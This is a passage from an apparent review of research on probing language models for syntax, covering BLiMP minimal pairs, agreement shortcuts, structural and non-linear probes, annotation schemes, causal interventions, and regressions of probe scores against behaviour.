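Warstadt and colleagues built BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, to cover more of English grammar than agreement. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, grouped into 12 phenomena. Linguists wrote templates for the sentences, and a program fills them with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000. The two sentences in a pair differ in at most one vocabulary item or in word order. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing gets 50%.

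Twenty English speakers each judged five pairs from every set to check the labels. The majority judgment matched the intended answer in 96.4% of cases, and individual judgments matched it in 88.6%. The table compares individuals with two models. The GPT-2 scores come from Warstadt and colleagues, and the BERT scores come from Salazar and colleagues, who used PLL.

| Phenomenon | Example (acceptable / unacceptable) | GPT-2 | BERT-large | People |
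|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 89.0 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 93.3 | 97.6 | 92.2 |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6 | 77.0 | 84.9 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 71.3 | 72.8 | 86.6 |
| All 12 phenomena | | 81.5 | 84.8 | 88.6 |

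By 2020, models matched people on agreement but not on quantifiers or islands, which are parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot move to the front. Graichen and colleagues review more recent results. Similar datasets exist for other languages. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) uses one with 16,000 Chinese pairs and another with about 83,000 German examples.

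### Strengths and limits of behavioural evidence

A minimal pair tests a model on its own task of predicting words, so the result is by definition a fact about the model's output. But many things besides grammar influence that output. Niu and colleagues list sentence length, word frequency, meaning, social bias and punctuation.

Minimal pairs cancel out much of this because the two sentences share most of their words. They can still differ in length, so *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) scores BLiMP sentences by their average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). Frequency can also favour one verb form. A model that ignored the subject and always chose the more common form, say "rust", would pass on "The keys near the cabinet". This rule was right for 65.9% of Gulordava and colleagues' original English sentences. Researchers can correct for this by adding a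 version with singular and plural swapped, "The key near the cabinets", where the right form is "rusts", and counting a success only if the model gets both versions right, so that always choosing the same form scores zero.

Behavioural tests also avoid the question of what the probe has learned. CoLA, a collection of about 10,000 sentences labelled as acceptable or not, was a common test of grammatical judgement before BLiMP. It required training a classifier on some of the labels, which raised the same question about what the classifier had learned.

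Asking a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical needs no training either, but to answer correctly the model must also apply the concept of grammaticality and put its answer into words. Millière describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3 models did poorly on such questions and tended to answer yes. When other researchers compared probabilities for the same sentences in minimal pairs, language models scored at or near the maximum on most of the phenomena. The critics replied that nobody can measure such probabilities in people, and that grammaticality is a yes-or-no matter rather than a comparison. Millière answers that the comparison still shows whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, and that differences in probability predict human judgements well. This is a good defence of the method, but it supports only a claim about sensitivity, because a model can rank "rust" above "rusts"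 without treating "rusts" as an error.

A behavioural test also doesn't depend on an annotation scheme. "Rust" is the right verb form whether "near" depends on "keys" or on "cabinet". The scheme can, however, affect a probe's results. *Schrödinger's Tree*, by Artur Kulmizev and Joakim Nivre, describes a 2020 experiment with structural probes for Universal Dependencies and for a variant in which function words such as "near" are heads. The two schemes were about equally easy to recover in some treebanks, but one was clearly easier to recover in others.

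But a test that makes no assumptions about structure cannot show why a model fails. If a model chooses "rusts" with the subject "keys", its hidden states may lack the link between "keys" and the verb, or they may contain it while the model relies on the nearest noun. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) allows for both kinds of explanation for BERT's failures, such as its insensitivity to malformed input, but considers it more likely that BERT does not need its syntactic knowledge for the tasks in question.

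The error may also be unrelated to the tree. Linzen and colleagues found that their LSTMs expected a plural verb after "The ship that the player drives", which contains no plural noun. They suspect that the networks treated "drives" as a plural noun. In other errors, the networks seem to have found the subject but got its number wrong. Telling these explanations apart requires looking inside the model or intervening on its hidden states.

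The remaining advantage of minimal pairs is that a set of them can isolate one rule, whereas UUAS averages over every kind of link. Templates make it easy to produce a thousand examples of that rule, but the examples are much alike. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues concede that the program produces oddities such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argue that both sentences of a pair are equally odd. That answers the objection about meaning but not the one about diversity, because a thousand pairs from one template are more like one test repeated with different words than a thousand separate tests. Natural sentences are more varied, but most of them are too easy, as the nouns-only network showed.

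### Shortcuts at work

One shortcut is to make the verb agree with the nearest noun, which works for most English sentences but always fails when that noun is an attractor. Guessing would be right half the time, so the below-chance results of the next-word LSTM in 2016 mean that attractors biased it towards the wrong form.

Later models were less prone to this but still made such errors. On BLiMP's agreement pairs, attractors lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 22 points and the LSTM's by 20. In one pair, GPT-2 gave the higher probability to "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill has resembled those photographs", while BERT favoured "have". Salazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had too little evidence to outweigh the singular name next to the verb, whereas BERT could also read the words after the verb. BERT's success on such a pair may therefore reflect extra context as well as better syntax.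 In a study of control verbs that Millière describes, GPT-2 had to match pronouns such as "himself" to the right person, and it also followed the nearest noun there.

BLiMP's pairs with "that" and "what" reveal another kind of shortcut. "Brett knew what many waiters find" is acceptable because "what" supplies the object of "find". "Brett knew that many waiters find" is unacceptable because the object is missing. If the sentence ends in "find the tray", only "that" is acceptable. A model that has learned the connection between "what" and the missing object should get both kinds of pair right. All the models that Warstadt and colleagues tested mostly preferred "that" in both, so they succeeded when the object was present and failed when it was missing.

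A preference for "that" over "what" would produce this pattern. Anyone who tested only sentences like the one about the tray would conclude that the models had mastered the rule. Warstadt and colleagues therefore advise against drawing conclusions about a grammatical concept from a single set of pairs. Test sets should include cases where the likely shortcut and the rule give different answers.

Passing such a test rules out the shortcut it targets, but the model may still use others. Warstadt and colleagues think it unlikely that GPT-2 could do as well as people on agreement without a general notion of grammatical number, but they would want further evidence, such as tests with invented words.

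### Why studies seem to conflict

In 2016, next-word prediction seemed insufficient for learning agreement, and in 2018 it seemed sufficient. BERT gets agreement right despite four attractors, yet it often does well on language understanding tasks when the words are in the wrong order. Kulmizev and Nivre argue that many such contradictions disappear once one separates the questions that the studies address:

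- Does this model learn a given aspect of syntax from this training data and this task?
- Can it learn that aspect?
- Does it need to learn it in order to do the task well?

An experiment answers the "does" question. One clear success also answers the "can" question, but a failure does not, because another training run or a better-tuned model might succeed. The language models of 2016 failed on the hardest agreement cases, but this did not show that next-word prediction could never teach a model to handle them, so Linzen and colleagues concluded more than their evidence supported. The LSTMs of 2018 succeeded, which showed that it could. BERT's results are compatible with theirs, since none of these models had seen a parse tree in training.

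Whether a model needs syntax is the hardest question to answer. In one study that Kulmizev and Nivre discuss, Goran Glavaš and Ivan Vulić trained BERT and RoBERTa to parse sentences, then trained them further on language understanding tasks. The parsing training barely helped. Unless the models had learned the syntax and it affected how they did the tasks, we cannot infer from this result that the tasks do not require syntax. A large improvement would have shown only that syntax can help, not that the tasks require it.

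Kulmizev and Nivre also distinguish syntactic structure from coding properties, the visible devices that express it, such as word order, inflection and function words. "The dog chased the cat from the room" has much the same structure in Finnish as in English, but English marks the subject and object mainly by position and Finnish by case endings. Agreement is also a coding property, and English uses it sparingly, mostly to show the number of the subject on a present-tense verb. High accuracy on agreement is evidence that a model tracks the relation between subjects and verbs, but it is little evidence of how the model handles the rest of the sentence.

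The same caution applies to negative results. Kulmizev and Nivre cite a 2021 study in which BERT kept 70% to 90% of its performance on language understanding tasks after researchers had shuffled, sorted, repeated or deleted words. This does not prove that BERT ignores syntax, because word order is only one way of marking syntactic relations. An English speaker can still tell who is chasing whom in "chases the cats the dog" because the verb is singular. The researchers also used versions of BERT that were trained further on the tasks, some of which may require little more than spotting key words. Their result therefore does not contradict Goldberg's finding, which concerns the original BERT filling in a verb.

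Averaging can also make results appear to conflict. BLiMP has eight sets on islands and six on subject–verb agreement, so islands count for more in the overall score. That ratio reflects how the designers divided up English grammar, not how much each phenomenon matters. Common verbs also dominate the average in tests on natural text, so a model that has memorised their forms can score well without a general rule. Kulmizev and Nivre suggest computing accuracy separately for common and rare verbs and then averaging the results.

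A UUAS of 80% and an agreement score of 97% are also averages over different things, so neither can confirm or contradict the other. Kulmizev and Nivre propose using probes and behavioural tests on the same phenomenon. For agreement, a researcher could check whether the probe links "keys" to the verb in the same sentences where the model must choose between "rust" and "rusts".

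## Why probe success is neither sufficient nor necessary for use

Two toy networks show that probe success is neither sufficient nor necessary for use. Each has a hidden state h = (a, b), where a and b are each +1 or −1, chosen independently at random. Network 1 outputs b, and Network 2 outputs the product ab, which is +1 when a and b have the same sign.

| a | b | Output of network 1 | Output of network 2 |
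|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In network 1, a linear probe recovers *a* perfectly because it only has to copy the first number. But changing *a* never changes the output, so the network does not use it. Probe success is therefore not sufficient for use.

In network 2, the output depends entirely on ab. For either value of a, ab is +1 half the time, so putting weight on a does not help a linear probe predict ab. The same is true of b. Training therefore drives both weights to zero, and the probe assigns every hidden state a probability of one half that ab is +1, which gives 50% accuracy. The probe fails on the property that determines every output, so probe success is not necessary for use.

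Better controls on the probe would not have exposed the problem in network 1, because that probe is already as simple as a probe can be, memorises nothing and works on new data. To tell a from b, a researcher has to change each one and observe the output.

The toy networks don't show how often trained models behave like this. That depends on what training leaves in the hidden states.

### Training on data where the property never varies

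Ravichander and colleagues built something close to network 1 from real text. They started with MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs for training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They made one similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large random samples of MultiNLI, in which the property varied.

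The models turned each sentence into a single vector, and a probe with one hidden layer predicted tense or number from it. The words that reveal the answer differed between the probe's training and test sentences, so memorising them would not have helped. The table gives the probe's accuracy for an LSTM that averages its hidden states over the sentence, where chance is 50%.

| Property | Model trained on varied data (%) | Model trained on constant data (%) |
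|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Subject number | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Object number | 76.11 | 75.48 |

Across four model designs and three properties, the probe's score fell by at most 2.6 points, and in two of the twelve comparisons the probe did slightly better on the model that could not have used the property. The automatic rules for tense and number agreed with the standard labels only 88% or 89% of the time, so the filtering probably missed some present-tense verbs. But those few verbs are unlikely to have made tense as useful as it might be in the full collection.

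When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same LSTM on the full collection, starting from random instead of pretrained word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. The pretrained vectors accounted for about two thirds of the probe's margin over guessing. The remaining third did not depend on whether tense could help with the task, since with random starting vectors the probe scored 63.75% when tense varied in the training data and 63.07% when it did not.

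In a last experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used letter strings instead of language. The models received pairs of strings and had to judge whether both began with the same letter, a task equivalent to network 2's. The researchers then inserted the letter "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still tell which strings contained it considerably better than chance. Models with smaller vectors did the main task equally well but kept less information about the "c", which suggests that networks store irrelevant details partly because they have spare capacity. Enlarging the probe did not reliably raise its accuracy.

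### Does this apply to BERT?

None of these models was a transformer, the type of network that includes BERT and GPT, and Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to later work. A more serious objection is that the inference results may show only that a pretrained model keeps what an earlier task required. Word vectors learned from large amounts of text reflect tense because tense affects which words occur together. Ravichander and colleagues make much the same point when they say that probing such a model mixes two tasks.

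The experiments with random starting vectors answer this objection in principle, though the probes recovered much less in those experiments. The objection still limits any conclusion about BERT. BERT's own task does require tense and number, so a counterexample for BERT should come from that task.

In a study of subject-verb agreement, Lasri and colleagues found that BERT's hidden states for nouns and verbs remove nearly all uncertainty about the words' grammatical number at every layer. When they masked the verb, information about its number built up at that position over the first seven layers. They point out that these results don't show whether BERT uses the encoding.

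Earlier probing had suggested that the subject's number is recoverable from every word in a sentence. In "The keys near the cabinet rust", a probe could learn from "near" or "cabinet" that the subject is plural. In *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information* (2023), Michael Hanna, Roberto Zamparelli and David Mareček intervened on BERT's hidden states and found that the model uses this information only at the subject and at words that agree with it, such as the verb. A probe can therefore recover the subject's number from a word where BERT does not use it. They also found that existing ways of scoring probes could not identify the words where BERT does use it.

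The exact list of words is less certain. Millière describes a 2023 study by Sophie Hao and Tal Linzen, who also intervened on BERT and found that the relevant encoding of number is mainly at the subject in early layers, spread over many positions in the middle layers, and mainly at the verb in late layers. Researchers therefore have to name the layer as well as the word when they describe where BERT uses number.

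The closest test for whole trees comes from artificial languages. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The nesting forms a tree, and Sharma and colleagues recovered both depth and tree distance by probing much as Hewitt and Manning did for sentences. But removing the directions the probe had found for depth had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task, and removing a few directions for distance had almost none.

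The models depended on a single attention link. Attention determines how much each position in a transformer draws on every other position. At a closing bracket, nearly all the attention went to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link.

The models may still use depth or distance. Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues indicate that attention uses the same directions to locate the matching bracket. A model may also store a property in several copies, so that removing one changes nothing. The experiment shows that very small models can stay accurate after losing what a tree probe reads. Grammatical number in BERT is the clearer counterexample.

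### What a probe reads and what moves the output

A recoverable property may account for very little of a hidden state. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reversed the usual experiment by trying to reconstruct hidden states from known properties. In a speech model tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could recover speech sounds from the top layers with reasonable accuracy, but information about those sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. This shows that probe accuracy does not indicate how prominent a property is. It does not prove that the model ignores the property, since one number out of 768 could still determine a verb form.

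Even when a probe reads something that the model uses, its weights can be a poor guide to which part matters. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model with 9 billion parameters. They told the model to answer questions of fact deceptively, with "True" or "False". To take the probe apart, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of many fixed directions, called features, most of which are inactive for any given input. The probe's score is then roughly a sum over features:

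w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

Here w is the probe's list of weights, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. The term w · dᵢ measures how well the feature's direction aligns with the probe's weights.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by this alignment and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in each feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would have given fewer than one. The team then removed sets of features, or the probe's whole direction, and counted how many answers flipped.

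| Removed from the hidden state | Answers that flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6 |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4 |
| 16 random features | 0.8 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's own score over three times as much as the features high on both lists, but flipped half as many answers. The formula helps explain this, because ranking by alignment ignores activity. A feature with alignment 0.9 that is never active contributes nothing to the score, while one with alignment 0.3 and activity 4 contributes 1.2. The set chosen with activity in mind did almost as well as the whole direction.

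The paper's title overstates its result. Removing the probe's direction flipped 18% of the answers, so this probe had found something the model uses. But the probe's weights did not show which features affected the answers. The study also covers only one layer of one model, and it tests for truth rather than syntax. The lesson for structural probes is that large entries in the matrix B do not identify the parts of the hidden state that matter for agreement.

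### Encodings that are not linear

A linear probe fails on Network 2 because the property is encoded in the product ab. The structural probe fails too. To represent ab as a distance, it would have to map (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the same point, since their products are equal, and do the same for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear transformation that does both maps every hidden state to zero.

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the matrix B but changed how the probe calculates distance. They replaced the ordinary dot product with a kernel, a function κ that measures the similarity of two vectors. Any suitable kernel gives a distance:

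distance(i, j)² = κ(hᵢ, hᵢ) − 2κ(hᵢ, hⱼ) + κ(hⱼ, hⱼ)

The number of adjustable parameters stays the same, so a better score cannot come from a larger probe. If network 2's hidden states are unchanged and κ is the square of their dot product, the squared distance between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is 4 − 8 + 4 = 0, and the squared distance between (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 4 − 0 + 4 = 8. The squared distance is 0 whenever the values of ab match and 8 whenever they differ, so the probe now recovers ab perfectly.

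This kernel belongs to the polynomial family. White and colleagues also tried the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives

distance(i, j)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. They trained the probes on the final layer of multilingual BERT. The table gives the UUAS in percent.

| Language | Linear | Polynomial | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 50.1 | 61.0 |
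| English | 58.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 57.1 | 63.1 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 67.6 | 71.9 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 54.4 | 57.0 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 55.3 | 61.7 |

The RBF probe beat the linear one in all six languages, and White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly. They suggested the RBF kernel does well because it resembles the attention formula. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (Pal and Pawar, 2024) simplified the non-linear probes and also found the RBF version more effective than the linear one on BERT.

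However, the RBF scores do not support the conclusion about encoding. The RBF distance between two words rises whenever ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² rises, so for any B it ranks word pairs exactly as the linear probe does. The minimum spanning tree depends only on that ranking, so an ordinary structural probe with the RBF probe's learned matrix would produce the same trees and the same UUAS. The RBF probe cannot read network 2 either.

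The gain must come from training. The RBF distance levels off for distant words, and White and colleagues note that this focuses the probe on nearby words, which are the ones that count toward UUAS. Similarly, the perceptron probe changed only the loss and gained 11.1 points in English. In both cases, the linear structural probe missed links that a linear transformation could have recovered.

The polynomial kernel is a fairer test of non-linear encoding because it gives the probe access to products that no linear transformation can supply. It improved results in English and Tamil but worsened them in the other four languages. So there is only weak evidence that BERT encodes trees in a way linear probes cannot recover, although network 2 shows that such an encoding is possible. A low score from a linear probe may reflect the probe's training objective, which is easy to check by training with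 a second objective.

### Probing for the wrong tree

A probe can also fail because the researcher trained it on a different grammar from the one the model follows. Suppose that in "The keys near the cabinet rust", a model attaches "near" to "keys" and "cabinet" to "near", as Stanford Dependencies does. The model's tree then shares four of its five links with the Universal Dependencies tree. A probe that reproduced the model's tree perfectly would score 0.8 on a test based on Universal Dependencies.

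Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared two syntactic analyses in 13 languages. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly to each other, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) treats prepositions and auxiliary verbs as heads. The researchers combined Hewitt and Manning's distance and depth probes to get directed trees, then scored the trees by the share of words attached to the correct head.

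For multilingual BERT, UD scored about 3 points higher than SUD on average at layer 7 and 4 points higher with a weighted average of all the layers. The gap varied widely between languages. UD scored higher by 10 points or more for Italian and Japanese in the layers that fitted it best, while SUD tended to score higher in some layers for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish.

The probes' scores therefore depend on the annotation, but UD's advantage does not show that BERT has learned UD. SUD trees are taller, averaging 5.9 links from the root to the deepest word, against 4.2 for UD. The more a language's trees grew under SUD, the larger UD's advantage was, with a correlation of 0.82. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* later found that structural probes have trouble with deep links in general, so the preference for UD may come partly from the probe.

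When Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on top of BERT, the parsers scored about the same on both schemes, with 89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD. This rules out the explanation that SUD is simply harder to learn. It also shows that BERT's hidden states contain enough information for a strong parser to produce either kind of tree, so a lower probe score for SUD cannot mean the information is missing.

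A gap of 3 or 4 points will rarely turn a successful probe into a failed one, but it matters when a researcher compares languages or layers. The model would appear to encode much less syntax for Japanese with one annotation than with the other, even though the model and the sentences are the same.

### Structure that the target leaves out

A structural probe's distances leave out the direction and type of each link. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* measured how well probes and the unmodified hidden states separate the types of link, using AUC (50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation). The polar probe, which trains angles as well as distances, reached 95%, the unmodified hidden states 80%, and the structural probe 74%. In learning to reproduce distances, the structural probe had discarded information about link types that the hidden states contained.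 English agreement depends on the type of link, since a verb agrees with its subject and not its object. A researcher who used only the structural probe could miss this information even though a linear transformation can recover it.

Other distinctions are missing from the annotation itself. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* used questions such as "What did she see him eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In the annotation, the pronoun ("him" or "he") is always one link from its verb and two links from "what". The probe, however, placed the pronoun closer to its verb in the "think" question than in the "see" question, but farther from "what". The difference in distance from "what" appeared in all 13 models.

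According to the theory of phases, "what" starts next to "eat" or "ate" and moves to the front of the question, crossing one boundary in the "see" question and three in the "think" question. Greater overall complexity would not explain why one distance grows while the other shrinks.

The study replaced the hidden state of the main verb with one from a question of another type. In the 8 models that fitted the theory, both distances moved in the predicted directions, whichever way the researchers made the swap. The models therefore do more with the main verb than UD distances capture.

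UUAS could be perfect for all these questions without revealing the difference between them. The difference did appear in the distances predicted by a probe trained on UD. The intervention changed other hidden states, but the study leaves open whether the model's choice of words depends on this structure. The study is therefore an example of UUAS missing encoded structure, and only a possible example of it missing structure the model uses.

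### Correct answers without a tree

A model can get subject-verb agreement right without using a syntactic tree, because making the verb agree with the first noun gives the correct form in many English sentences. If a model follows that rule, a probe that finds no tree is correct, and the model's success on those sentences is not evidence that the probe missed one.

Control verbs, which determine who performs the action of a second verb, illustrate the problem. Mary is the one to leave in "John told Mary to leave", but John is the one to leave in "John promised Mary to leave". Choosing the nearest noun before "leave" therefore gives the right answer for "told" but the wrong one for "promised". *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested such sentences in English, Chinese and German. Qwen3-14B Instruct, a chat model with 14 billion parameters, picked the right paraphrase for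 95.8% of the sentences like "told" but only 58.3% of those like "promised", where guessing gets 50%. Anyone who tested only sentences like "told" would have concluded that the model used syntactic structure, which it may not have needed to answer them.

The same experiment provides evidence that probe success is not sufficient for use. A linear probe recovered the right person from that model's hidden states every time, for both kinds of sentence. In the smallest chat model, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, the probe was 90.3% accurate on "promised" sentences, but the model answered only 25% of the questions about them correctly. An accuracy that far below chance suggests that the model followed the nearest noun even though better information was available.

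These figures come from only 24 sentences of the "promised" type. Lu and colleagues also reported the best result from many layers and combinations of words, which inflates the probe's score. And the sentences were so similar that the probe may have needed only to detect the class of the main verb, not identify who leaves. The 65-point gap is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but its exact size is unreliable.

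To establish that a probe has missed a property the model uses, a researcher has to show that changing the property changes the model's output and that the probe fails to recover the property. A correct answer from the model and a low probe score are not enough.

### What the counterexamples refute

Networks 1 and 2 show that probe success is logically neither sufficient nor necessary for use, but the evidence from trained models is stronger against sufficiency than against necessity. Inference models encode tense even when it cannot help them with their task, and BERT encodes the subject's number at words where it does not use it. By contrast, none of the studies of kernels, annotation schemes and questions identifies a property that a model has been shown to use and a reasonable probe has been shown to miss.

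The counterexamples show that models do not use every property a probe can recover, but they do not refute claims that a model uses a particular one. For example, *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) altered what BERT's hidden states encode about the boundaries of relative clauses, such as "that the cat chased". This changed BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs in the way English grammar predicts. The evidence that BERT uses this information comes from the intervention, so it does not assume that probe success is sufficient for use.

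They are also consistent with the weaker requirement of Lasri and colleagues, that any property the model uses can be recovered by some function of the hidden states. In network 2, multiplication is such a function.

Probe success is neither sufficient nor necessary for use, but it can still be evidence of use. As a made-up example, suppose a model uses half of the properties a researcher might test, and a probe recovers 90% of the used properties and 60% of the unused ones. A success then raises the probability that the model uses a property from 50% to only 60%, because the probe also recovers many unused properties. A failure lowers it to 20%. Ravichander and colleagues likewise remark that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one.

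This advantage depends on how well the probe suits the encoding. If the probe recovered only 65% of the used properties, because it was linear or trained on the wrong trees, a failure would lower the probability of use only to 47%. Researchers should therefore try another loss, another annotation scheme and a probe that can read products before drawing conclusions from a failure. The evidence from a successful probe is limited because the probe also recovers 60% of unused properties, and further probing of the same hidden states cannot reduce that share.

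## Whether probe scores predict behaviour

A probe score cannot show that a model uses the trees the probe recovers, but it might still help researchers compare models. If models with a higher UUAS also got more minimal pairs right, a probe would be a quick way to judge how well an unfamiliar model handles syntax. A single model might also do best on the sentences whose trees a probe recovers best. Agarwal and colleagues tested both ideas in 2025 and found little support for either.

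### A regression across 32 models

The 32 models had between 14 million and 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one read from left to right, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Pythia. Seven read in both directions, and four were versions of T5, which reads its input in both directions and writes its output from left to right. The models included RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, but not BERT itself.

Agarwal and colleagues trained the structural, orthogonal and head-word probes on every model. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's context-free vector from its hidden state. They then ran the probes on the acceptable sentences in BLiMP and recorded the share of links recovered. For behaviour, they used each model's accuracy on the BLiMP pairs. A regression with one data point per model related the two:

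BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

Such a regression could find a relation that has nothing to do with syntax, because a model with more informative hidden states might do better with any probe and on any test. The control probe was meant to detect this. It takes two words with the same part of speech in a sentence and predicts the distance between their vectors in GloVe, an older set of context-free word vectors. These distances reflect word meaning rather than sentence structure.

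| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the probe score accounts for, minus a correction for the fit expected by chance, so it can fall slightly below zero. The structural probe accounts for about 5% of the variation. Its slope corresponds to an increase of about 1.3 points in BLiMP accuracy for every 10-point increase in UUAS, but the p-value of 0.117 is too high to rule out a slope of zero. The only probe with a p-value below 0.05 is a control that uses no information about trees, and its effect is tiny.

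Agarwal and colleagues conclude that recovering syntax with linear probes does not predict performance on such tests at all, but 32 data points are too few to support so strong a claim. An adjusted R² of 0.049 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong one. The uncertainty is larger than this interval suggests, because models from the same family, such as the four sizes of GPT-2, are not independent. The negative result is clearer for the head-word probe, whose correlation is almost exactly zero, with an interval from about −0.35 to 0.35.

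For all three syntactic probes, models with better probe scores tended to do slightly worse on subject–verb agreement, where a syntax tree should help most. These differences could easily be due to chance.

### The exception of anaphor agreement

When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the regression for each of 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement gave a significant result. In these pairs, a pronoun has to match the noun it refers to, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" rather than "herself". The adjusted R² was 0.268 for the structural probe (p = 0.019 after correction for the number of phenomena) and 0.364 for the orthogonal probe (p = 0.002).

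They distrust this exception because the control probe produced one like it. Its scores predicted accuracy on irregular word forms with an adjusted R² of 0.299 (p = 0.009), although distances between GloVe vectors should have little to do with choosing the right form of a verb. A syntactic probe can likewise match one phenomenon out of 13 this well for reasons other than syntax. They add that the anaphor result may result from running many tests, even after the correction.

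The control does not explain the anaphor result, however. It did not predict anaphor agreement, and adding it to the regression left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged, at 0.168 (p = 0.040). The head-word probe gives a better reason to doubt the result, because it also recovers dependency trees but had an adjusted R² of only 0.005 for anaphor agreement. The structural and orthogonal probes gave similar results, but this adds little support because they are two versions of the same method.

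### Finding the link that matters

An average over whole trees might hide a relation that exists for the one link that determines which sentence in a pair is acceptable. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at four difficult sets of BLiMP pairs and identified this critical link in each acceptable sentence. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the link joins "prints" to "aggravate". In sentences such as "Brett knew what many waiters find", it joins "what" to "find".

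They left out sentences whose annotation lacks this link. For example, Universal Dependencies attaches the subject of "have alarmed" to "alarmed", although "have" agrees with the subject. This left 236 and 345 pairs in the two agreement sets, and 972 and 885 in the two sets with "what".

They then checked how often the structural probe's result on the link matched the model's result on the pair, with both right or both wrong. In three of the four sets, most models had match rates between 40% and 60%. The head-word probe gave similar results.

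That looks like tossing a coin, but the match rate one should expect depends on how often the probe and the model succeed. The following percentages are invented:

| Probe finds the link | Model passes the pair | Match rate if unrelated | Highest possible match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 52 | 100 |
| 90 | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 82 | 100 |

In the third row, a match rate of 50% would mean that the model never passed a pair unless the probe found the link, which is the closest relation these success rates allow. In the last row, a match rate of 82% would mean no relation. Both success rates varied widely between the models in the study, so the range of 40% to 60% probably covers different strengths of relation. Reporting how often each model passes when the probe finds the link, and how often when it doesn't, would be more informative.

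Timing is also a problem, as Hewitt noted about the first structural probe. The probe uses the hidden state for the correct verb, but a left-to-right model has no such state when it chooses between "aggravate" and "aggravates", because it has processed only "The prints of every vase". A mismatch therefore does not show that the model had lost the information about the subject. It would be better to probe the hidden state for "vase", from which these models predict the verb, and check whether the subject can be recovered there.

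Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether each model's UUAS was higher on the sentences it got right than on those it got wrong, using all 67 sets of pairs. In 41 sets, none of the 32 models showed a significant difference in that direction. Only eight sets showed one for at least five models. The test has little statistical power on easy sets, because a model that passes 95% of 1,000 pairs leaves only 50 failures to compare. But many of BLiMP's sets produce plenty of failures, so low power is unlikely to explain the whole result.

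UUAS may vary for reasons that have little to do with the choice in a minimal pair. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* found that probes tend to miss long and deeply nested links. A long sentence with nested clauses will therefore tend to have a low UUAS, even if its subject and verb are adjacent and the model easily chooses the correct verb form.

### What a weak correlation leaves open

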